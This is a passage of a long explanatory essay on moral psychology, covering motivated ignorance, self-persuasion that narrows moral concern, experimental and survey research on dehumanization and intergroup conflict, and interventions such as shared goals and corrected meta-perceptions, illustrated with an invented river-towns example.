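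If both shoppers start out thinking harm is 60% likely, the constrained shopper needs evidence before she can buy. Her best plan is to look for evidence that would lower her estimate to exactly 50%. She can do this 80% of the time, as long as she learns in the remaining cases that harm is certain (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6). She therefore buys 80% of the time and causes harm in half of those cases, or 40% of all cases. The shopper with a moral preference would again learn the truth, buy 40% of the time and do no harm.

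Rabin assumes that the constrained shopper updates her beliefs correctly, so her bias lies entirely in which evidence she chooses to look at. He also proves that, however much effort it takes to get information, she is at least as likely to cause harm as the shopper with the matching moral preference. Both give the same weight to the grapes and to the effort of finding out, but only the shopper with the moral preference also weighs the harm. So whenever the two would choose different evidence, the shopper with the moral preference chooses the evidence that leads to less harm.

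Rabin notes that the doubt can be about which moral standard applies as well as about facts, so *q* could be the probability that the upper town owes the lower town a share of the river. A resident with a moral constraint would then have a reason to avoid both the dry wells and the old treaty that settles who owns the water. It never occurs to the water engineer that anyone downstream has a claim, but he might have asked long ago whether they did if no answer could have hurt his town.

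Rabin quotes a speech that Richard von Weizsäcker, a former German president, gave on the fortieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Weizsäcker said that anyone who sought information could not have failed to notice that Jews were being deported, and that there were many ways to avoid burdening one's conscience. Rabin observes that such accounts tend to mix people who really did not know with people who only claimed not to. His model concerns people who really did not know because they had avoided finding out.

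*Do I Really Want to Know?* reports experiments in which some people who seemed to care about others chose not to learn the consequences of their decisions. The results agree with a 2007 study by Dana and colleagues, in which people showed less concern for a partner when they could avoid learning exactly how their choice would affect him. If people simply preferred fair outcomes, offering them free information should have had the same effect as giving it to them.

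Rabin's model works only if the shopper doesn't mind manipulating her own beliefs or is unaware of doing so. If she held herself fully responsible for what she chose to learn, she would behave like the shopper with a moral preference. People seem to differ in this. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), Saccardo and Serra-Garcia report experiments with over 9,000 participants, of whom 30% preferred to limit their ability to distort their beliefs, while over 40% preferred to enable it, even when this was costly. Kunda thought that people don't realize their goals are biasing their reasoning, but many of these participants seem to have known in advance that their judgment could be biased and wanted to allow it.

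### The cost of caring less

A person who can't avoid the facts may still change how much weight she gives them. Rabin (1994), in *Cognitive dissonance and social change*, began by observing that people feel bad when they break their own moral standards, so they do less wrong than would serve their material interests. But the same discomfort also pushes them to persuade themselves that what they do is moral.

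This simplified illustration of the idea uses invented numbers and is not Rabin's own model. A person who takes something from a rival gains *G* but feels guilt of *wH*, where *H* is the guilt she would feel if the rival counted fully and *w* is the rival's moral weight, normally 1. She can lower *w*, but talking herself into it takes effort equal to (*c*/2)(1 − *w*)², which is small for a slight change and grows quickly after that. The number *c* measures how hard it is for her to find a convincing reason to care less.

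If she takes, her total cost is

*wH* + (*c*/2)(1 − *w*)².

Lowering *w* reduces her guilt at a rate of *H* and increases the effort of self-persuasion at a rate of *c*(1 − *w*). She does best to stop where the two rates are equal, at *w* = 1 − *H*/*c* (or at zero, if *c* is less than *H*). With *H* = 10 and *c* = 20, the best weight after taking is 0.5. Her guilt is then 5 and the effort is 2.5, for a total of 7.5.

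She would therefore take a gain of 8, but someone whose *w* is fixed at 1 would not, because that person would feel 10 units of guilt. Before the opportunity arose, both would have said truthfully that the rival counted fully, so a questionnaire about moral concern could not have told them apart. If the gain is only 7, neither takes it, and neither has any reason to lower *w*, because they have done no harm and feel no guilt.

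The size of the gain determines whether she takes, but it doesn't affect how far her concern falls afterwards, which depends on the harm. If the harm *H* rose to 16, the best weight would be 0.2 and her total cost would be 9.6. The guilt she would feel at full concern would rise by 6, but her total cost would rise by only 2.1. In this illustration, the more she harms people, the less weight she gives them afterwards.

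In this model, *c* represents Kunda's limit. If the rival is a neighbour with an obvious claim, *c* might be 50. With *H* at 10, the best weight would then be 0.8 and the total cost 9, so she would turn down a gain of 8. She would take that gain only if *c* were below 25. This fits the expectation that convenience narrows people's concern more easily for animals than for neighbours.

In the illustration, she can change only *w*, so the other denials are left out. A real person could also tell herself that the harm is slight, which lowers *H*, or that she caused only part of it. If either is easier for her than caring less about her rival, she will feel better about taking while *w* stays close to 1. The illustration shows how self-interest could narrow moral concern, but not that people usually relieve their guilt this way.

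### Do people adjust their values in practice?

Östling's *Economic Influences on Moral Values* (2009) presents a fuller model of the same kind, based partly on Rabin's work. In it, consumers choose both what to buy and how immoral they consider it. As in the illustration, the penalty for self-deception grows with the square of the distance from a person's original values. The model predicts that people who consume more of something they think wrong will come to see it as less wrong.

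Östling discusses a 1958 experiment by Mills that comes close to testing this. Schoolchildren gave their views on cheating before and after competing for a prize in a contest that let the experimenter detect cheating. On average, those who cheated came to find it more acceptable. Because Mills had recorded the children's earlier views, lenient children cheating more can't alone explain the result. But the children chose whether to cheat, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their views.

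Östling studied adults using the World Values Survey from 1999 to 2004, which covered about 101,000 people in 70 countries. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how justifiable they found various acts. If people excuse what they do or would like to do, the rich should be more tolerant of acts that become more common as income rises, and the poor should be more tolerant of acts that tempt people who are short of money.

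The answers mostly fitted. Poorer people were more tolerant of benefit fraud, and richer people of speeding and of paying for sex. The differences were small, with the rating of prostitution rising by 0.6 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, from the lowest income bracket to the highest. Smoking in public buildings did not fit, since richer people in industrialized countries smoke less but were no less tolerant of it. Östling doesn't regard the evidence as conclusive, because he had to judge which acts go with higher incomes, and a survey at one point in time can't rule out that other differences between rich and poor explain the results. The questions were also about acts, so the answers don't show whether people had changed their view of the victims.

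### When a stronger conscience does more harm

Changes in people's values may last. Östling describes a slippery slope in which a person does a little of something she thinks is wrong, adjusts her values, and makes her next decision by the lower standard. If she doesn't foresee this, she can lose those values completely. She may then be better off with a rule that forbids the act than with one that allows a little of it.

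Other people's values can also weaken. Rabin showed that increasing people's distaste for being immoral can increase the amount of immoral activity, which he attributed to people's influence on one another's beliefs. To extend the illustration, suppose one resident of the upper town can gain 8 by taking water, and her neighbours can gain only 2.7 each. With *H* = 10 and *c* = 20, taking carries a burden of 7.5 for any of the neighbours, which is more than they would gain, so at first they refuse. The resident with the large gain takes, and comes to give the lower town a weight of 0.5.

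Now suppose her neighbours adopt her view and start from a weight of 0.5. Lowering it to *w* carries a penalty of (*c*/2)(0.5 − *w*)², and their best choice is to go down to zero, for a total penalty of 2.5. A gain of 2.7 is now enough, so they all take.

In a town where people feel less guilt, with *H* at 4, the first resident also takes water, but she has less guilt to talk herself out of, so her weight falls only to 0.8. Neighbours who start from 0.8 would lower it to 0.6 if they took water. Their guilt and the effort of talking themselves out of it would total 2.8, more than the 2.7 they would gain, so they don't take any. The town where people feel more guilt therefore takes more water.

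This happens only because the first gain was large enough to outweigh a strong conscience. If it had been 5, the resident with *H* = 10 would have refused, and her neighbours would have kept giving the lower town its full weight. The resident with *H* = 4 would have taken, losing 3.6 by doing so. A strong conscience protects the lower town as long as nobody upstream can gain enough to outweigh it.

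## Does exclusion come before the harm or after it?

In the illustration of moral weights, the resident who takes the lower town's water cares less about the town afterwards, because caring less relieves her guilt. Bar-Tal's conflict model also allows the opposite order, in which people first exclude a rival from the norms that protect others and then find that they can harm it. When a town both despises its neighbour and has taken its water, an outsider can't tell which came first. The two orders can also work together. The resident takes the water only because she can talk herself into caring less, so the excuse makes the harm possible even though she adopts it later.

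Experimenters can test the two orders separately because they control what happens first. To test whether exclusion permits harm, they change how participants see a target and then record how participants treat that target. To test whether harm leads to exclusion, they tell participants about harm that the participants or their group have done and then ask how they see the victims.

### Woodlice with names

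Researchers can't ask people to kill one another, so Webber asked students to kill woodlice. The students dropped them down a tube into what looked like a killing machine made from a coffee grinder. The tube didn't reach the blades, and the grinding the students heard was only bits of Styrofoam. Woodlice have no human qualities to lose, so in the first three of his four studies Webber made some of them seem more human, the reverse of dehumanizing.

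In the first study, 78 students saw ten woodlice in separate cups, labeled with names such as Ethan or Speckles for some students and with numbers for others. The students could then volunteer to kill the woodlice or earn the same course credit by reading an essay. About 73% volunteered when the woodlice had numbers, compared with 50% when they had names.

The third study, with 40 students, used names and numbers again but let the students decide how many woodlice to kill. On average, they killed 3.85 of the ten when the cups had numbers and 2.15 when the cups had names. In the second study, 35 students read either a scientific description or one in which woodlice had distinct personalities, felt human emotions and mated for life. Those who read the scientific description killed two on average, and the others killed one. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054),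 even after Webber adjusted for how similar each student had earlier said insects were to people.

Webber assigned the names and descriptions before the students made any choice, so the killing can't have caused the difference in presentation. These studies are evidence, then, that a person's view of a target can affect whether he harms it. It is less clear what the names changed. When Webber asked the students whether woodlice had humanlike qualities, their answers did not differ reliably in any of the three studies. He suggests that the names worked without the students noticing and that some of his questions were badly worded. But a woodlouse called Speckles also seems to belong to somebody, and students may have spared it out of consideration for whoever named it. A name also marks out an individual, as it did for John in the experiment about the broken thumb.

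Webber argued that students killed less because the names made the killing harder to justify. In a mediation analysis, students' ratings of how justified the killing was accounted for much of the effect of the names. However, he collected these ratings after the killing. In the first study, the volunteers gave theirs after feeding ten woodlice into the machine, while those who declined had killed nothing. People who have just killed ten creatures have a reason to believe it was all right. The ratings could therefore be partly excuses rather than the beliefs that allowed students to kill, and Webber could have told the two apart only by asking students before they chose.

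His results for guilt were inconsistent. In the first two studies, the names and descriptions made no reliable difference to how guilty the killers felt. Webber points out that in the first study anyone with qualms could avoid the killing, so those left to answer had few qualms whatever the label. In the third study, the students who killed named woodlice felt guiltier than those who killed numbered ones. This result is more convincing because the students who killed despite the names were probably less squeamish and had also killed fewer, both of which would be expected to reduce their guilt.

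In the fourth study, Webber made all 42 students kill ten woodlice. Half of them first read that the species was primitive and unevolved and that it consumed vegetation much as bacteria do. These students found the killing much easier to justify (5.34 against 3.21 on a seven-point scale) and felt somewhat less guilt, though the difference in guilt again narrowly missed significance (p = .054). But the text also described the woodlice as a pest that could ruin gardens, much like Opotow's harmful beetle. The students may therefore have felt less guilty because the animal did damage, whether or not they thought it primitive. Webber acknowledges that he can't separate the two explanations.

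None of the four samples was large, and most of the effects on killing and guilt were close to the threshold of significance. Such effects often shrink or vanish when other researchers repeat the work. In the findings' favour, Webber changed how human the woodlice seemed in three different ways, and the students' behaviour or guilt shifted in the expected direction each time.

### Making sense of harm already done

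Other researchers first used the grinder to study the opposite order, with the harm coming first. According to Webber, Martens and colleagues designed the task to study how killing leads to more killing, because people who have killed want to believe that it was justified. In an earlier experiment, Webber and his co-authors had every participant kill some bugs, then told some of them that previous participants had also killed willingly and others that previous participants had refused. Those who heard that others had killed felt less distress. Their relief came after the killing and depended on what they heard about other people, since the experiment had not changed the bugs.

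*Not quite human* (Castano and Giner-Sorolla, 2006) reports three experiments on how people see the victims of their own group. Participants read about mass killing by a group they belonged to: humans killing aliens, the British killing Aboriginal Australians, or White Americans killing Native Americans. The experiments then measured how strongly participants infrahumanized the victims.

Brennan (2024), in *Rethinking Models of Subtle Dehumanization in Social Psychology*, describes the measure used in the experiment with aliens. Participants rated how strongly the aliens felt each of 59 emotions. Other people had already rated how unique to humans each emotion was, so the researchers could correlate the two sets of ratings. A participant who thinks the aliens feel a lot of fear and anger but little shame or nostalgia is treating them as less than fully human.

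Participants infrahumanized the victims more when they learned that their own group was responsible. Knowing only that the victims had died in great numbers did not produce the effect, which matters because people might think less of any group that has suffered a catastrophe, perhaps because it seems weak or unlucky. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest that when a group's conduct threatens its members' self-image, they regain their composure by seeing the victims as less human.

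They also found that participants felt more collective guilt on learning of the killings, but how guilty they felt was unrelated to how much they infrahumanized the victims. Denying the victims' humanity could still have relieved guilt. The people who felt guiltiest at first would have had the most reason to deny it, and if doing so then made them feel less guilty, the two tendencies could cancel out. Castano and Giner-Sorolla think that a person may see the victims as less human while also supporting reparations to them.

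Čehajić and colleagues reported similar results in 2009. According to Brennan, they reminded some Serbian participants of their group's responsibility for the genocide of Bosnian Muslims in the 1990s, and these participants then rated Bosnian Muslims lower on uniquely human emotions. Chileans of European descent did the same with Indigenous Chileans. But Brennan notes that in both of these studies, and in one by Castano and Giner-Sorolla, the interaction the claim depends on was not statistically significant, and the researchers interpreted the pattern within it anyway. Several of the samples were also small groups of psychology students.

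### Three attempts to find the effect again

Brennan and his supervisors therefore ran three preregistered studies. In the first, 252 UK residents read about people in Lagos, Nigeria. Some read how climate change harms them and how UK residents contribute to it, some read about the same harm but with oil companies responsible, and others read about life in Lagos with no mention of harm. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much people in Lagos typically felt each of 16 emotions.

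Participants who read about the UK's contribution felt more responsible than those who read about oil companies, at 63 points out of 100 compared with 44. But they did not dehumanize the people of Lagos. They rated them at 53.9 for pleasant emotions that only humans are thought to feel, such as hope and admiration, compared with 50.7 in the oil company group. This difference could have been due to chance, and it was the opposite of what the theory predicts. For unpleasant emotions thought to be uniquely human, such as guilt and shame, the ratings were 43.6 and 44.8 respectively.

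Reading about harm did affect the ratings. Regardless of who was responsible, participants thought that people suffering from climate change felt less joy and hope and more fear and resentment than people described as living ordinary lives. This reflects sympathy or common sense, but a researcher who compared a harmed group only with an unharmed one could misread the lower ratings of hope and love as a denial of the group's humanity.

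The second study was about textile workers who make cheap clothes, with either British shoppers or company directors held responsible. The third returned to Lagos with a different measure. The results followed the same pattern. Brennan concludes that the tendency to infrahumanize people one's group has harmed may be less common than researchers often assume.

These studies weaken the claim but don't refute it, because the harms were so different. A person who buys a cheap shirt contributes only a little, along with millions of other shoppers, to a worker's bad conditions. She can use Bandura's other mechanisms, telling herself that her share is tiny or that the company is to blame. Someone who learns that his nation carried out a massacre has fewer such excuses, and he may be more likely to believe that the victims were not quite like his own people. Nobody has yet shown that this is why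 the results differ, and the original experiments would be more convincing if an independent team had repeated them with larger samples.

### People in real conflicts

Participants in these experiments did not have to live with what they had done. Studies of people who have caused or supported serious harm are more realistic, but they rarely establish whether the exclusion or the harm came first. Webber describes a study by Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo of prison staff in the United States. Guards who carried out executions disengaged morally more than the counsellors and priests who supported the prisoners, and more than guards who had no contact with death row. The executioners may have taken the job because they already thought little of the prisoners, or they may have come to think little of them in order to keep doing it. As Webber says, we can't tell from the study's design when they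 began to disengage.

Surveys of public opinion during a conflict have the same problem. Maoz and McCauley (2008), in *Threat, Dehumanization, and Support for Aggressive Retaliatory Policies in Asymmetric Conflict*, asked what predicted Israeli Jews' support for harsh policies toward Palestinians, including concrete coercive measures and the more hypothetical removal of the Palestinian population, known as transfer. Perceived threat and dehumanization each predicted support, even after the researchers controlled for respondents' hawkishness, education and socioeconomic status.

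Maoz and McCauley found that perceived threat helped predict support for harsh measures even after accounting for how far a person dehumanized the other group. So some people seem to support these measures because they are afraid, even if they don't see the other side as less than human. This differs from Bar-Tal's conflict model, in which threat leads to harm only by leading people to degrade the other group. But the survey can't show that dehumanization came before the support. Respondents who had long favoured coercive measures might have come to see the targets as less human, which would produce the same correlation.

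Changing what people believe about the other side can help show which comes first. *They see us as less than human* reports ten studies with 3,440 participants from conflicts on three continents. Americans who learned that Arabs or Muslims openly dehumanized Americans became more likely to dehumanize them in return. But increasing people's dehumanization of another group did not make them think that the group dehumanized them. In a further, correlational study, Americans who thought Arabs dehumanized them were more supportive of aggressive policies toward Arabs, such as torture, partly because they dehumanized Arabs in return.

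So people may exclude others in response to being excluded. This makes it harder to tell whether exclusion or harm came first in a long war than in a one-evening laboratory study, because each attack in a war follows one injury and precedes another. If residents of the upper town hear that people downstream call them thieves, they may decide that they owe those people nothing and close the sluice further, which gives the lower town more reason to call them thieves.

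### Two meanings of being in a conflict

The five studies in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* are useful here because they measure how people value each side, separately from how they behave in a fight. The researchers describe a person's preferences as

*u* = *x* + *αx*ᵢ + *γx*ₒ,

where *x* is what the person gets, *x*ᵢ is what a member of their own group gets and *x*ₒ is what a member of the other group gets. The number *α* measures altruism toward one's own side. The number *γ* resembles the weight that the upper town's council gave to its neighbours' losses, except that it can also be negative, when a person wants the other side to lose. People are parochial to the extent that *γ* is lower than *α*.

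Earlier studies had often measured parochialism by comparing how generous people were to insiders and to outsiders. But a completely selfish person gives nothing to either, so she looks unbiased even if she despises the outsiders. The researchers avoided this problem by having participants divide money between a member of their own group and a member of the other group, keeping none for themselves, so that selfishness couldn't affect the choice.

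These preferences helped predict who would do harm. In the second study, 193 fans of two rival German football clubs could put money into a pool that benefited their own side and cost the other side. Fans who were more altruistic toward their own side contributed more, as did more parochial fans. The same was true in the third study, of 425 American Democrats and Republicans, although the preferences explained only about 4% of the variation in harmful contributions. This fits the view that exclusion, or at least giving outsiders little weight, comes first and makes harm more likely. But supporters of rival clubs and parties have usually been at odds for years, so their preferences may have come from earlier quarrels.

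The fourth and fifth studies tested whether conflict changes the preferences. The fourth took place among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia whose members regularly fight neighbouring groups. The researchers compared 61 people living near hostile settlements with 50 living several days' walk away. In the previous six months, 54% of the first group had been involved in violent conflict, compared with 16% of the second. The first group was more generous to other Nyangatom but no more parochial toward a specific hostile group. Across both groups, 100 of the 111 people favoured their own side moderately.

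In the fifth study, 236 Americans rated how much conflict they saw within each of five pairs of groups, such as Christians and Muslims, or people who eat meat and people who don't. Each participant then divided money within the pair they had rated most in conflict and the pair they had rated least. They were slightly more parochial in the high-conflict pair, by 0.14 standard deviations, and no more or less altruistic toward their own side.

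The two studies reached different conclusions about whether conflict makes people parochial, but they measured conflict differently. The Nyangatom who live far from the border fight less, but they may think the hostile group is just as dangerous as people near the border do. If parochialism depends on how serious people think a conflict is, rather than on whether they have fought in it, both results make sense. The researchers suggest this reading, which would also explain how the upper town's residents could turn against their neighbours without ever standing guard at the sluice.

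Neither study shows whether exclusion or harm comes first. Nobody assigned the Nyangatom to live where they do, and as the researchers point out, people who are both parochial and devoted to their own side may seek out fights. In the fifth study, people may see more conflict with a group because they already dislike it. The researchers say they would need to observe changes in preference after an outside shock.

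### What an outside shock can reveal

A drought is such a shock, because residents' contempt for their neighbours can't cause it. Suppose 80% of residents in the upper town think fairness applies to the lower town, and the share falls to 60% after a dry summer. In a similar valley that had normal rain, the share falls from 80% to 75%, perhaps because of a change in the national mood. If the two valleys would have changed by the same amount without the drought, the drought accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points.

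This comparison can show that scarcity narrowed people's scope of justice, but not whether it narrowed before the harm. To learn that, someone would also have to survey the residents after the rain failed but before the council closed the sluice. If most of the narrowing had happened by then, exclusion came first. If it happened only after the wells ran dry, people were probably excusing what their town had done. Even if the narrowing came early, residents who could see that the council was about to close the sluice might already have been preparing their excuses.

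Webber describes a study by McAlister, Bandura and Owen that addresses part of this question. They measured moral disengagement and support for military force among US citizens before the September 2001 attacks and again in the following weeks. Both had risen, and the rise in disengagement statistically accounted for the rise in support for force. Because both rose within weeks, old prejudice can't be the only cause.

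The study has no unaffected comparison group, since everyone in the country lived through the attacks. It also measured disengagement and support for force at the same time, so people may have decided to back a war first and then looked for ways to feel comfortable with it. And moral disengagement includes many excuses besides exclusion, so it could have risen without anyone's scope of justice narrowing.

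### Vermin who are also traitors

Some psychologists doubt that people who commit atrocities see their victims as less than human. If they are right, dehumanization would explain little of the harm, whether it came before or after. Over (2019) makes this case in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*. She questions the hypothesis that people see the victims of group violence as similar to animals or things, and that seeing them this way weakens the ordinary inhibitions against harming them.

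Much of the evidence for the first part comes from propaganda, but Over argues that researchers have read it selectively. Nazi writers called Jews parasites, but they also called them criminals, murderers and traitors, and neither a rat nor a machine can betray anyone. Both kinds of insult appear in the same texts. In 1939, Hermann Esser called Jews weeds and worms, and also swindlers and thieves. In a 1944 pamphlet, the Nazi propaganda office called them an infection and accused them of wanting to rule the world. An infection cannot want anything, so the writer must have been thinking of people with wicked intentions.

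Animal names also don't always degrade people. Rwandan propagandists called the Tutsis snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Over adds that even if White Americans associate Black Americans with apes in laboratory tests, as some studies have found, it doesn't follow that they think the two are alike. A rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without trying to eat the square.

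She challenges the second part on the grounds that people care tenderly for some nonhuman creatures and may attack people for their human qualities. For example, only a being that can plan can be guilty of a plot. On this view, much group violence is closer to moral violence, which needs a victim who can be blamed.

One of Brennan's studies of criminals gives this some support. Participants were less willing to grant parole to offenders with bad traits that only humans have, such as corruption and arrogance, than to offenders with bad traits that animals might share, such as stupidity. He had not predicted this, and the corresponding study of machine-like traits showed no similar pattern, so he advises caution. Across the 11 studies in his thesis, with 1,748 participants, he found no evidence of the subtle kinds of dehumanization, in which people attribute fewer human emotions or traits to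 others. This finding does not cover open claims that a group is not fully human, which Landry and colleagues reviewed.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) replied in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that Over had attacked a position nobody holds. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020) argue in *Commentary on Over (2020)* that she refutes the claim that people see victims as identical to animals, when theories of dehumanization say only that people see them as similar in one or two respects. A person can therefore see a man as a criminal, which only a human can be, and still see him as like an animal in lacking a conscience. They also object that if calling people rats counts as evidence that the speaker sees them as human, it's hard to know what would count as evidence that he doesn't.

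They also concede that researchers have assumed, without testing it, that crediting someone with a humanlike mind is enough to make people morally concerned for them. A mind may not be necessary either, since people's concern for babies and embryos depends on regarding them as human lives, not on what they can think. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues propose that people judge others by how closely they match a typical human, so someone can fall short on one dimension, such as conscience, but not on another, such as intelligence. They would reserve the word "dehumanization" for cases where falling short makes people reluctant to count someone as human. In other cases, they say, it would be simpler to speak of denying people certain emotions or abilities.

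Most of the research doesn't meet this requirement. Participants who attribute less nostalgia to a victim, or who kill a numbered woodlouse more readily than a named one, have not clearly removed anything from the category of human beings. But whether the word "dehumanization" fits may not matter much for how people narrow their scope of justice. A Nazi official who thought of Jews as scheming enemies could put them outside the protection of the law as completely as one who thought of them as vermin. Over's argument counts against one explanation of how people exclude others, but it doesn't settle whether they do.

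Brennan cites the sociologist Aliza Luft, who studied the Rwandan genocide and the Holocaust and argues that dehumanization can result from violence as well as precede it. On her account, calling victims vermin can justify killings already under way and ease the killers' guilt and trauma. Over notes that some perpetrators of mass violence told interviewers afterwards that they had not seen their victims as human. They may have been remembering how they felt at the time, or repeating a belief they adopted later because it was easier to live with. Propaganda printed before the killing doesn't depend on the killers' memories, but it records what its writers wanted people to believe, and many readers may have joined in for other reasons.

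## What keeps people's scope of justice wide during a conflict?

People need a reason that makes it look acceptable to exclude a rival from their scope of justice, whether they do so before or after harming it. Researchers have tried to give rivals interests in common, studied how norms affect the excuses people make, and corrected what rivals believe about each other. Courts and constitutions can protect a rival even when nobody's opinion of it improves.

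### Giving rivals a goal they share

The best-known attempt to mend relations between two hostile groups took place at a summer camp in Oklahoma. It involved 22 boys, and the psychologist Roger Brown called it the most successful field experiment ever conducted on conflict between groups (Simply Psychology, *Robbers Cave Experiment*). In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) describe choosing boys who did not know one another, forming them into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and making the groups compete. The groups were soon trading insults and raids, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

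The staff first tried contact alone. Over about two days, they brought the groups together seven times, for meals, films and fireworks, and left the boys to themselves. Each group kept to its own side, and two of the meals ended in food fights. The groups were still hostile even though the tournament was over.

Sherif and colleagues then introduced what they called superordinate goals, which both groups badly wanted to reach and neither could reach alone. The staff secretly shut off the camp's water, put two boulders over the valve and stuffed the tank's faucet with sacking, so that thirsty boys from both groups had a reason to work together. According to the science-video publisher JoVE, the groups also helped start a truck and pooled their money to see a film. The boys' opinions of each other improved a great deal, as these percentages show.

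| | Rattlers, before | Rattlers, after | Eagles, before | Eagles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4 | 36.4 | 7.5 | 23.2 |
| Choices of most disliked boys that went to the other group | 75 | 15 | 95 | 47.1 |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53 | 4.5 | 76.9 | 22.6 |

None of these measures shows whether the boys thought fairness applied to the other group, but their behaviour is more informative. The groups had begun taking turns to enter the mess hall because they quarrelled over who went first. By the last evening, they were using the same rule, without prompting, to decide who performed at the campfire. On the way home, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for all 20 boys on the bus, although they knew it would have paid for everything they wanted for themselves. Sharing resources and making sacrifices are two of the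 three attitudes that mark inclusion in the scope of justice.

The experiment is good evidence that hostility can fall quickly, but weaker evidence that shared goals were the reason, because there was no comparison camp where the boys spent the same days together without such goals. The staff who interviewed the boys about their friends and enemies also knew what the researchers expected. And because the boys influenced one another, the study is closer to a single case of two groups than to 22 separate cases. PsyBlog's *What The Robbers Cave Experiment Reveals About Group Behaviour* notes that critics have raised both ethical and methodological objections, and Sherif and colleagues called producing the friction an "unpleasant task".

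A shared goal helps most when cooperation creates more of what both sides need, as when opening the valve gave everyone water. The river towns would be in a similar position if together they could repair a leaking canal that neither could afford to repair alone. If there is nothing to repair, every litre the upper town keeps is a litre the lower town loses.

Rivals can also unite against a common enemy. Sherif had used this method in a 1949 study but rejected it at Robbers Cave because it widens the area of conflict. If the two towns joined forces to take water from a third, they might include each other in their scope of justice but exclude the third town.

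### Norms that make people look for excuses

When the conflict of interest can't be removed, a society can still disapprove of people who treat outsiders unfairly. But according to the Justified Discrimination Model of Cícero Pereira, Jorge Vala and their colleagues, prejudiced people who know that society condemns prejudice look for an acceptable reason before they discriminate. They may decide, for example, that the other group is a threat. They can then discriminate and still think of themselves as fair. Lima-Nunes and colleagues adapted this model for their work on immigrants.

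*From infra-humanization to discrimination* (Pereira, Vala and Leyens, 2009) reports two experiments that varied how human a disliked group, Turkish people, seemed and measured discrimination as opposition to Turkey joining the European Union. Participants discriminated more when the group seemed less human. Symbolic threat, the belief that a group endangers one's values and way of life, helped to explain the link. In the second experiment, it did so when the researchers had activated a norm of equality but not when they had emphasized meritocracy. Perhaps people who are thinking about merit don't need threat as a justification, because they can tell themselves that the group has not earned better treatment.

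People also seem to choose a reason that suits the decision. Pereira, Vala and Costa-Lopes (2010), in *From Prejudice to Discrimination*, analysed survey answers from 36,566 people in 21 European countries. Realistic threat, such as a danger to jobs or safety, explained more of the link between prejudice and opposition to immigration than did symbolic threat, such as a danger to values. In a second study, of 940 people in Switzerland and 1,514 in Portugal, only symbolic threat explained the link between prejudice and opposition to letting immigrants become citizens. Immigrants who already live and work in a country can hardly take more jobs by becoming citizens, so a worry about values is easier to defend. This fits Kunda's view that people adopt a conclusion they want only if they can make it look reasonable.

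Surveys like these can't show that the excuse came after the prejudice, since people may dislike immigrants because they feel threatened by them. Experiments on self-esteem provide better evidence that the reasons work as excuses. Pereira, Álvaro and Vala (2018), in *The Ego-Defensive Role of Legitimacy*, led participants to believe that they had discriminated, which lowered their self-esteem. In a study with 116 participants, justifying the discrimination by either kind of threat cancelled this effect.

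The model therefore predicts that a norm against prejudice will fail when people have a respectable reason for breaking it. A conflict of interest often supplies one, as when a dry summer poses a real threat to the upper town's water supply. Another accepted norm, such as meritocracy, may also supply one. The norm against prejudice could even narrow the scope of justice, because participants in the study by Lima-Nunes and colleagues justified discriminating against people by excluding them from that scope. Someone who felt no pressure to be fair to immigrants would have less need to argue that fairness doesn't apply to them.

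If the model is right, a norm protects people better when others check the excuses for breaking it. For example, if the upper town published its reservoir levels every week, people could check a councillor's claim that the town was about to run dry. This is an inference from the model, which mainly explains how people get around a norm and doesn't measure how much discrimination the norm prevents.

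### Telling people what their rivals think

Some excuses depend on false beliefs about the other side. People tend to dehumanize a group that they think sees them as less than human, and they often overestimate how much it does. *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions* (Landry, Schooler and colleagues, 2022) cites a nationally representative study in which American Democrats and Republicans thought the other party dehumanized them nearly three times as much as it did.

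In three preregistered experiments with 4,154 participants in all, the researchers told some partisans about this finding. These partisans saw the picture of human evolution that researchers use to measure dehumanization, and learned that each party rated the other as more human than the other party thought it did. They then rated the other party. The comparison groups read nothing.

In the first trial, the researchers excluded people who misunderstood the correction but could not exclude anyone from the comparison group for that reason, so the two groups might have differed from the start. They fixed this flaw in the second trial, with 920 participants, and the correction still reduced dehumanization.

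The third and largest trial used a representative sample and measured the effects twice. Immediately after the correction, participants who had read it dehumanized the other party 0.56 standard deviations less than those who had read nothing (2,513 people across the two groups). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who read the correction would dehumanize the other party less than a random person who didn't about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the correction had no effect. About six days later, when 2,127 people answered again, the difference was 0.32 standard deviations. At that rate of decline, it would halve about every eight days and almost vanish within a month, but two measurements can't show whether it kept shrinking or levelled off.

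The correction had less effect on how participants said they would treat the other party. The researchers measured what they called anti-democratic spite, which was agreement that a participant's own party should, for example, redraw electoral districts to win seats even if that might be technically illegal, or do everything it could to hurt the other party even if that harmed the country in the short term. Of all their measures, this one comes closest to the scope of justice, because it measures whether people would set fair rules aside to beat a rival. Spite fell by only 0.10 standard deviations at first, and after six days the difference was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. In the second trial, spite did not fall reliably, and the correction had no effect on Republicans' spite in either trial where the researchers analysed the parties separately.

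The measured drop in dehumanization may also overstate how much people's views changed. Participants had just learned how others answered on the same scale, and that researchers consider low ratings a sign of dehumanization. Some may have given higher ratings for that reason alone. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that, because the comparison group read nothing, they can't be sure how much of the effect came from the correction and how much from merely mentioning dehumanization.

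Similar corrections have failed or not lasted elsewhere. Landry and colleagues cite research by Pavetich and Stathi, who tested an article suggesting that Muslims recognized Americans' humanity. In four of the five studies that measured dehumanization, the article did not reduce it compared with a neutral control. Those participants dehumanized the other group much less to begin with, so there was less to correct. In an experiment by Lees and Cikara, a related correction worked at first, but the effect was gone a week later.

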